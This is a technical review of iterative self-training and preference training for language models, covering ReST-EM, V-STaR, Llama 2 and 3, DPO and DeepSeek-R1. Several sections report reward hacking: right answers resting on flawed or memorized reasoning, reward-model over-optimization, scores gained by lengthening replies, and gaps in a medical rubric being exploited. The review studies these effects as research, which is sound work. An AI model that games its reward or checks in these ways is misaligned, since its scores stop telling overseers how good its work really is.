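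The cap is meant to keep easy problems from dominating the training set, but its effect is modest. For the earlier mix of easy, hard and very hard problems (success rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.001, with 32 rollouts each), a cap of 10 lowers the easy problems' share of accepted solutions from 91% to 86%. The very hard problems still supply only about 0.3%.

On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. PaLM 2-L scored 41.0% on the test problems after two rounds and 41.9% after three. The total gain was 6.34 percentage points for PaLM 2-L and 5.94 for PaLM 2-S. On APPS, the gains were 6.4 points for PaLM 2-L and 5.6 for PaLM 2-S*, but a second round lowered scores there and on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising steadily, as expected from the inequality. Singh and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted, since APPS has only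 about a third as many training problems as MATH.

To test whether multiple rounds helped, the team also ran a single round on MATH with three times as many solutions per problem. PaLM 2-L scored 40.3%, 1.6 points less than after three ordinary rounds. This is only weak evidence for using multiple rounds, because the runs were too expensive to repeat. In another experiment, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000, which the team attributed to chance.

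Training on the model's own solutions beat training on human-written ones, even when both sets had one solution for each of the same 5,000 or so questions. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model learns more easily from text that resembles its own. However, PaLM 2-S improved more when trained on PaLM 2-L's solutions than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the questions.

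The gains were largest on questions that the base model answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time, and smaller on those below 25%. Restarting from the base model in each round gave clearly higher scores on HumanEval than continuing from the latest model, as ReST does, but similar scores on APPS.

### Variety across rounds

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, ran the loop on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and measured how much the models' solutions varied. In each round, the model wrote 96 solutions to every question. The team removed wrong answers and duplicates, then fine-tuned on the rest, starting again from the base model. They found this restart crucial for the best results.

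When a model already fine-tuned on human solutions generated the first batch, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 41% to 48% for the smaller model and from 48% to 53% for the larger one, and stopped rising after two rounds. When the loop started with only two worked examples, accuracy rose from 5% to 31% for the smaller model and from 3% to 40% for the larger one, and took four or five rounds to level off. The number of useful rounds thus depended partly on how much the starting model had already learned. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reached similar scores.

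Havrilla and colleagues measured how much solutions varied in their text and, separately, in their sequence of calculations. Both kinds of variety rose over the first two rounds, when accuracy was also rising fastest. After that, the variety of calculations leveled off or fell slightly, while accuracy rose slowly. By the fourth round, almost every solution from the 13-billion-parameter model had unique text, but its variety of calculations had peaked after the second round. A filter that removes only exact duplicates would not have revealed this change.

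Training longer on a fixed set of human solutions made the outputs less varied from the start. Going from two to four passes over the data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36% to 41%, but the average number of distinct correct solutions in 96 attempts fell from 3.7 to 2.9. The early rounds of the loop avoid this loss of variety by adding new solutions. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly drawing on what they had learned before the loop began, but this is still disputed.

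### Learning from failed attempts

On hard problems, most of a model's solutions fail the answer check. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used these failed solutions, along with the correct ones, to train a second model to judge whether a solution is correct. In each of three rounds, a generator, which was a Llama 2 or Code Llama model, wrote 16 solutions per problem. The correct ones went into the training set for the next version of the generator, and both correct and incorrect ones went into the judge's training set. The judge was trained on pairs of solutions to the same problem to give the correct one a higher probability. At test time, the generator wrote many solutions and the judge picked one.

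This raised test accuracy by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming over earlier methods. Some of those comparisons are uneven, because V-STaR picked the best of 64 solutions while the STaR-style baseline had a single attempt. But V-STaR also beat two fairer baselines that picked from 64 solutions. One used a judge trained only on solutions from the initial fine-tuned model, and the other collected all 48 solutions per problem in one round. A fourth round on the programming problems added just 0.3 points.

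The failures mainly helped with choosing among finished solutions. When Hosseini and colleagues used the judge to select the generator's training data, keeping the 8 highest-rated of 64 solutions, they saw no substantial gain. The judge learned to treat any solution with the right final answer as correct, so, like the answer check, it can accept flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer.

*ReST-RL* (2025) selects promising openings of rollouts by reward, has the model write new endings, and then improves those endings with reinforcement learning. This beat ordinary GRPO on several programming benchmarks.

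*Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (Cao, Sathe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that trains a model directly on its failures. The team worked with small models that solve problems over several turns by running code or searching the web, and that often get stuck repeating a failed step. The teacher was GPT-4.1, a much stronger OpenAI model that scored 90.4% on their MATH test. They first fine-tuned each student on the teacher's successful rollouts, which raised Llama-3.2-3B from 27.8% to 55.5%.

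In each later round, the student attempted every training question once. Training then raised the probability of the teacher's rollout relative to the student's own, more strongly if the student had answered incorrectly or repeated itself more than the teacher had. The next round continued from the updated student.

| Llama-3.2-3B on MATH | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
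| Accuracy | 55.5% | 58.6% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 61.0% |
| Repetition score (0 to 1) | 0.678 | 0.568 | 0.346 | 0.345 | 0.348 |

As in ReST-EM, most of the gain came early. The test had 770 problems, so the drop in the fourth round amounts to eight problems and could easily be chance. In every round, the teacher's solutions were the target and the student's were examples of what to avoid, so the series does not show a model improving on its own successes.

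Cao and colleagues tested the simpler loop on two other students, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, by fine-tuning them on their own correct rollouts. One round did not raise average accuracy on either mathematics or web search questions, and the models repeated themselves more. The test was narrow, since it used one rollout per question and only questions that the teacher's solutions had already covered. ReST-EM drew 32 or 64 rollouts per problem and started from a base model.

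### How often right answers rest on wrong reasoning

Researchers call a solution with a right answer and faulty reasoning a false positive. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied them in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned by reinforcement learning with only its final answers checked. Four annotators sorted the flaws into six types:

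| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Tries n = 1, 2 and 3, then states a rule for every n | 21 |
| "Miracle steps" | Writes the right answer after confused working that does not lead to it | 21 |
| Unproven assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the right area | 18 |
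| Harmless errors | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these are lapses in otherwise sensible solutions. Miracle steps are more serious, because the written reasoning did not produce the answer. To see where such answers might come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, the AIME competition, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with the other flaws. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorized some answers from its training text. Choosing questions whose answers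 are hard to guess therefore does not remove the problem.

They also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions. Among solutions with the right final answer, the reasoning was faulty in 14% of GPT-5's (4 of 29), 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's (8 of 27), 42% of Claude 4 Sonnet's (11 of 26) and 48% of o4-mini's (12 of 25). These rates are higher than one would expect on ordinary problems, because the team chose questions on which every right answer from the small Qwen3 model came with faulty reasoning. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), in which people graded solutions to olympiad problems, also found that leading models often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

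Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found false positives, solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, in every model and dataset they tested. Neither repeated sampling nor tree search made them much rarer. Pass@k is especially affected because one false positive among the k attempts is enough to count the problem as solved. Code has a similar problem, since a wrong program can pass incomplete tests.

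Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and several open models were poor at checking the reasoning in solutions, which makes them unreliable filters. Mang and colleagues gave their reward model a separate marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem and had it score the whole solution. Reinforcement learning on those scores reduced miracle steps by 71% compared with rewarding final answers alone. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The method requires a rubric for every problem and relies on a model to apply it.

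## Llama 2 and Llama 3: rounds guided by human preference

Many requests, such as for a poem, have no right answer that a program can check, but people can usually tell which of two replies they like better. Meta used such comparisons to train the chat versions of two families of open models, Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024. Both families are now dated, and some leading developers have since replaced the scoring method, but Meta's reports describe the rounds in detail.

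### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs one number, a score, instead of probabilities for the next token. Developers fit the scores to human choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring reply a to reply b depends only on the difference between their scores:

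P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the request and r is the score. If the annotator chose reply c and rejected reply d, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x,c) − r(x,d)).

If both replies score the same, the predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores one point higher, the chance is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Adding five points to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a score only measures how a reply compares with others to the same request, not whether it meets a fixed standard.

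In best-of-k selection, which Meta calls rejection sampling, a model writes k replies to each request and the developer fine-tunes on the one that a reward model scores highest. If four replies score −0.4, 0.3, 1.1 and 2.0, the last one enters the training set. Under the reward model, there is a 71% chance that a person would prefer it to the runner-up and a 92% chance that they would prefer it to the worst reply.

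This way, every request supplies a training example, even if all four replies are bad, whereas a proof checker would reject all four. Best-of-k also distinguishes between acceptable replies, unlike a pass-or-fail check. If a reply scores higher than a share u of the model's replies, selection multiplies its probability by k·u^(k−1). With k = 10, the best replies become ten times as likely, and the median reply becomes about 1/51 as likely.

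### Llama 2

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta first fine-tuned the model on 27,540 requests and replies. The fine-tuned model's replies were often as good as those written by annotators, so Meta had the annotators compare replies instead. They wrote a request, chose between replies from two versions of the model, and marked on a four-point scale how much better the chosen one was. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It added a margin to the loss that required a wider gap between the two replies' scores when the annotator had a strong preference.

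The resulting scores were much less reliable than a proof checker. On held-out pairs, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotator 80.7% of the time when one reply was significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when the two were nearly equal. Its overall accuracy was 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Meta used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Annotators compared the model's replies, and their comparisons arrived in weekly batches. As the chat model improved, its replies became less like those the reward model had learned from, and a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on unfamiliar text. So before training each new version, Meta collected comparisons of replies from the latest existing version and used them to update the reward model.

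Through V4, Meta used only best-of-k selection and fine-tuning. The largest model, Llama 2 70B, generated the replies, and Meta distilled it into the smaller models by training them on the selected replies. Meta then added PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, starting from the fine-tuned model. The PPO reward was the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

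Up to V3, each version learned only from the previous version's replies. The models improved overall but lost some abilities. V3, for example, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems. From then on, Meta also included the best replies from all earlier versions. It reports that this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures. Polu and colleagues had likewise kept the successful proofs from every round.

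The measured improvement from the rounds depends on the judge. According to Meta's reward models, Llama 2 beat ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead was smaller, but the final version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters, using a different set of over 4,000 requests, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of cases, called 31.5% a tie, and preferred ChatGPT in the rest. The different requests and the option of a tie make these results hard to compare, but the results are consistent with some of the improvement being specific to the reward model.

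### Llama 3

For Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters, Meta ran six rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the steps:

1. Annotators compare replies from two different models, and sometimes edit the better one to improve it further.
2. Meta trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out pairs of similar quality.
3. The best chat model from the previous round, or the best one for a particular skill, writes between 10 and 30 replies to each request. The reward model selects one.
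4. Meta fine-tunes the pre-trained model on these replies, together with other synthetic examples and a small amount of human-written data.
5. The fine-tuned model then learns from the newest comparisons through direct preference optimization (DPO).

DPO trains the chat model on comparisons without using a separate reward model. It treats the change in a reply's log-probability since the start of this step as the reply's score, and puts that score into the Bradley–Terry loss:

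loss = −log σ( β log [π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − β log [π(d|x) / π₀(d|x)] ).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start of the step, and β sets the scale. Meta found that DPO needed less compute than PPO for large models and gave better results, especially on following instructions. Meta used only the newest comparisons for this step because their replies were most like those of the model in training.

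The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so it can decrease even while the chosen reply becomes less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls faster. To prevent this, Meta added a second term that rewards the model for giving the chosen reply a high probability.

Selection by score worked better in some areas than in others. In early rounds the training data contained too many emojis, exclamation points and apologies, and Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. Best-of-k selection did not improve tool use, such as calling a search engine. In programming, smaller models improved when trained on a larger model's solutions, but training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own solutions did not help and sometimes made it worse.

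To fix this, Meta ran the code. It produced about a million programming dialogues and kept only those whose code passed syntax checks and tests. About 20% of the solutions failed at first but passed after the model revised them. The model also wrote the tests and could change them after a failure, so this check was weaker than a fixed test suite.

Another filter used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade code for correctness and style, and kept only code that got perfect grades. At first this lowered benchmark scores, mainly because it removed too many of the hardest requests. Meta revised some replies to those requests until they passed.

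### Preference training with known answers

The preferred reply in a pair can be chosen by checking its answer instead of by a person. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied the method to questions with known answers, starting from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. In each round, the model wrote 20 or 30 solutions per question. The team paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not, then trained the model on these pairs with DPO plus a loss term for the probability of the right solution. Each round started from the model trained in the previous one.

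| Test | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) | 77.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | not run |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | not run |

On GSM8K, the gains shrank from 17.5 points to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5. Pang and colleagues see this as a sign of an upper limit, especially because the questions stayed the same throughout. Pairs also became harder to find, since each one needs both a right and a wrong solution. On the science questions, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 and then 5,000, because the model no longer got many of the questions wrong. For later rounds, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to produce more errors.

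A control run on GSM8K supports using repeated rounds. One round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds.

The extra term was also essential. In the first round, DPO without it reached only 61.8%, and the right solutions became less probable during training. Fine-tuning on the right solutions alone, as in STaR, reached 65.2%. It made the wrong solutions more probable along with the right ones, which may explain the difference.

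### When a higher score means a worse reply

When training against a reward model goes too far, the score keeps rising while the quality people care about levels off and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. Measuring it with human judgements would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then selected replies, or trained a language model, to score highly on a small reward model, and used the 6-billion-parameter model to measure the true quality of the results.

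They expressed the distance from the starting model as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With quality set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the measurements:

- best-of-k selection: quality = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: quality = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain and β the later decline. Both depend on the reward model. For best-of-k, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. The divergence for best-of-k is log k − (k−1)/k, so the curve can be worked out for any k. The constants here, α = 1 and β = 0.25, are chosen only for illustration:

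| Replies per request (k) | Divergence | Distance d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 2.43 | 1.56 | 0.95 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-k formula using data up to k = 1,000, then found that it held up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A penalty on distance, like the one Meta used in PPO, had the same effect on true quality as stopping the training earlier, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

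Two kinds of error produce this curve. If a score is the true quality plus random noise of equal variance, half of any increase in the score is real, so this noise slows progress but never reverses it. Quality falls only if the reward model is wrong about unfamiliar replies. For example, it may have learned from ordinary replies that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after the extra text stops helping.

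Fresh comparisons address this second kind of error. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance into m rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add β·d·log m to the final quality under reinforcement learning. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds directly, using a chat model with 410 million parameters and a larger reward model in place of human annotators. Over-optimization decreased over four rounds but persisted, and for most methods the gains became small after the third. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the chat model from its original fine-tuned version was most robust, because models that continued from a later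 version often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Meta's recipe for Llama 3 had pooled the comparisons and restarted in a similar way, but the models in this experiment were about a thousand times smaller than Meta's largest.

DPO has the same problem even though it uses no reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. In *AIPO* (2024), repeated rounds of preference training on synthetic data improved scores but also made the model more likely to gain them by writing longer replies.

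Collecting more comparisons helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either log M or the divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 22%. The rule closely matched their experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It also gives developers a stopping point, because the divergence should grow only as fast as log M.

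### Rubrics and judges that reason

By 2026, some developers had replaced the single-number reward model with a generative reward model, a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score or picks a winner. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as such a judge, using reinforcement learning on human comparisons. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge of this kind compares every pair of rollouts for a request. With 16 rollouts, that would be 120 comparisons, which requires far more compute than 16 separate scores.

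The advantage depends on model size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), reward models that output a single number were more accurate than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but they improved little even at 70 billion. The generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion.

The way developers train the judge also matters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares methods for training a 4-billion-parameter judge of creative writing. Accuracy rose from 60.0% to 60.7% with STaR, 64.7% with distillation from a larger model, and 83.2% with GRPO. STaR may have done badly because the judge chose between only two options, so lucky guesses would have supplied much of its training data. These figures measure agreement with another model's labels rather than with people, and that model agreed with human votes 79% of the time.

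Many of these systems also score replies against rubrics. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this approach in a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek uses rules and test cases for tasks they can check. For the rest, it prepared tasks with rubrics and dropped reward models that give a single score. The model in training judges the rollouts itself. Reinforcement learning improves its judging and answering together, so better reasoning can improve both.

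DeepSeek reports that this makes the scores very robust and requires only a small, varied set of human annotations. A judge that shares the writer's parameters may also share its blind spots. The human annotations provide some outside correction, which is missing when a model judges itself with no human input.

Rubrics may reduce over-optimization, but they do not eliminate it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues that separate criteria make a reward harder to exploit. It also cites a proof that over-optimization arises among the highest-scoring replies, where a reward model that gives a single score cannot reliably distinguish excellent replies from good ones. Best-of-k draws its training examples from those replies.

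*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a counterexample from a model trained on medical requests with a strong judge. Three leading models compared its replies with the original model's. They favored the trained model on 85.8% of requests when they used the rubric, but favored the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The training judge had applied the rubric well, but the rubric left out important ways a reply could be bad. *CARE* (2026) proposes updating the rubrics during training as new failures appear, much as Meta collected new comparisons for each version of Llama 2.

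## DeepSeek-R1: selected rollouts from one model used to train the next

Developers can train a model without a reward model when the questions have known answers, and DeepSeek did this for most of R1's training. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out long working before it answers. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 with a report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that gives the training steps, the amounts of data and the scores of the intermediate models. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a peer-reviewed account by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), appeared in *Nature* that September. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME competition, close to the 79.2% scored by o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

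DeepSeek began with a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The pipeline starts from this model three times:

1. **R1-Zero** is the base model after reinforcement learning alone.
2. **Dev1** is the base model fine-tuned on a few thousand cleaned-up rollouts from R1-Zero.
3. **Dev2** is Dev1 after reinforcement learning.
4. **Dev3** is the base model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, including about 600,000 selected reasoning samples from Dev2.
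5. **R1** is Dev3 after a final stage of reinforcement learning.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
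| Aider-Polyglot (software engineering) | 12.2% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| IFEval (following format instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (wins according to a model judge) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no worked examples because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. It instructed the model only to reason first and then answer, putting each part inside its own tags. A program rewarded correct answers, which it checked against the known answer or by running the model's code on tests, and gave equal weight to a second reward for using the right layout. DeepSeek avoided reward models here because it had seen language models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

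The algorithm was GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of rollouts for each question, 16 in this case, and each one receives a reward r. Its advantage A is

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If all 16 use the required layout, the layout reward adds the same amount to each and doesn't change the advantages.

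| Right rollouts out of 16 | Advantage of each right rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | no update | no update |

The full objective adds two safeguards. For each group, training raises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − βD.

Here ρ is the rollout's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function limits this ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so raising a successful rollout's probability beyond 1 + ε times its original value brings no further benefit. In the reinforcement learning that produced Dev2, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which allows an elevenfold rise. A lower setting stopped the model from learning from many tokens, while a higher one risked instability. The second safeguard, D,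 measures how far the model in training is from a reference model, and β sets the weight of this penalty. DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the model's drift without tying it to the base model.

PPO, the older algorithm that Meta used for Llama 2, usually needs a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished rollout. This prediction is hard when the model may later revise what it has written. DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on MATH problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. At its default setting, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after tuning. So GRPO's main benefit was that it needed less memory, computation and tuning.

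R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. The model generated 8,192 at a time, enough for 16 steps, so it always trained on rollouts from a recent version of itself. Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest level of MATH problems, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

The rollouts also grew much longer. Words that suggest checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and rollout length and accuracy both jumped. Some of the improvement therefore depended on letting the model write more.

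"Reinforcement learning alone" describes only what happened after the base model was trained. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, some web pages in the base model's training text contained many answers written by OpenAI models. The text also included a lot of mathematics and code, which had exposed the model to reasoning. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model released before o1, so its training text could not have included a reasoning model's output. It then scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. Copying from o1 is therefore an unlikely explanation for the improvement, but the result does not settle whether the training created new abilities or drew out existing ones.

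DeepSeek had also tried to follow AlphaGo Zero more closely by splitting answers into parts and searching over them. There were far more possible continuations than in a board game, so DeepSeek limited the search, but the model could then get stuck on a poor line of reasoning. It was also hard to train a network to judge partial answers well enough to guide the search. Sampling complete rollouts and checking their answers avoided both problems.

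### Dev1 and Dev2: making the reasoning readable

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Its training had covered only questions with checkable answers, so it was also weak at general writing and at following instructions.

To address this, DeepSeek took several thousand varied questions and had R1-Zero answer each one multiple times. It kept rollouts with a correct answer and a readable format, and removed those that contained repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using the human rewrites as examples, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on this data for two to three passes.

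DeepSeek says it took this step mainly for product reasons, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. It also warns that this style, which it engineered, may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

Fine-tuning raised the IFEval score from 46.6% to 71.7% but lowered the AIME score from 77.9% to 59.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples. The rewriting may also have removed something useful, since DeepSeek acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might go beyond familiar human methods. No experiment distinguishes between the two explanations.

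Reinforcement learning with the same kind of checks then raised the AIME score to 74.0%, recovering most of the loss. To keep the reasoning readable, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores.

### Dev3 and R1: a larger selection and a fresh start

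Dev2 reasoned well but had improved little as a general assistant, so DeepSeek used it to generate training data for another model. Dev2 answered a large set of reasoning questions several times each, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers. When a program could not check an answer against the known one, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, to check it. DeepSeek also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks.

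This gave about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many of them from the data it had used to train DeepSeek-V3. Mathematics and programming made up three quarters of the combined set. The samples averaged 5,355 tokens, so the whole set was about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion in the base model's original training.

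DeepSeek discarded Dev2's parameters and fine-tuned the base model again, for two to three passes over this set. The resulting model, Dev3, scored higher than Dev2 on AIME (78.1% against 74.0%) and most other tests, with no reinforcement learning of its own. Selection should produce this result if the student imitates well. But the AIME gain amounts to little more than one problem out of 30. The training data for Dev3 also included programming and writing examples that Dev2 was not trained on, which probably explains Dev3's large gain on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek reports no run that continued from Dev2 on the same data, so the benefit of restarting is unknown.

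In the final stage, DeepSeek trained for helpfulness and safety, for which it had no exact check. It trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled, whereas Meta had used human annotators for such comparisons. DeepSeek trained a second reward model on 106,000 replies labelled safe or unsafe. It used these reward models only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. In a longer trial, the helpfulness score had kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell, the same over-optimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

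AlpacaEval rose from 62.1% to 87.6% in this stage, while AIME rose by less than two points. From R1-Zero to R1, AIME rose by only 1.9 points, and scores fell on several other tests, including CNMO (by 9.3 points) and GPQA Diamond (by 4.3). Passing rollouts to a fresh model twice thus brought readable reasoning, better programming and much better general replies, but the large gain in mathematics had already happened during R1-Zero's single run.

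### Who has to do the exploring

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These are known as distilled versions of R1, although the reasoning samples came from Dev2. To test whether a small model could do as well by learning from its own attempts, DeepSeek trained one of the same starting models, Qwen2.5-32B, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science.

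| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Distillation from the larger model | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The first model was trained on more than 5 million of its own attempts, at 512 rollouts per step. The distilled model was trained on 800,000 examples, two or three times each, and scored within 1.4 points of Dev2 on AIME. With a single answer, it scored higher than the first model's 60.0%, even though DeepSeek got that score by taking the most common of 64 answers.

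A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes, and a 32-billion-parameter model writes good long solutions less often than a much larger one. This is consistent with DeepSeek's early experiments, in which reinforcement learning on a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful improvement on AIME because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning later succeeded with Qwen2-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics, suggesting that the starting model's training matters as well as its size. Singh and colleagues had seen a milder version of this limit on smaller models when PaLM 2-S learned more from a larger model's solutions than from its own.

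The comparison leaves out the cost of the teacher. Training R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000, not counting the base model or earlier experiments. More than two thirds of that went to training R1-Zero, where most of the exploration happened. This is expensive for anyone training only one small model, but a developer can pay for the exploration once and reuse the results for many students.

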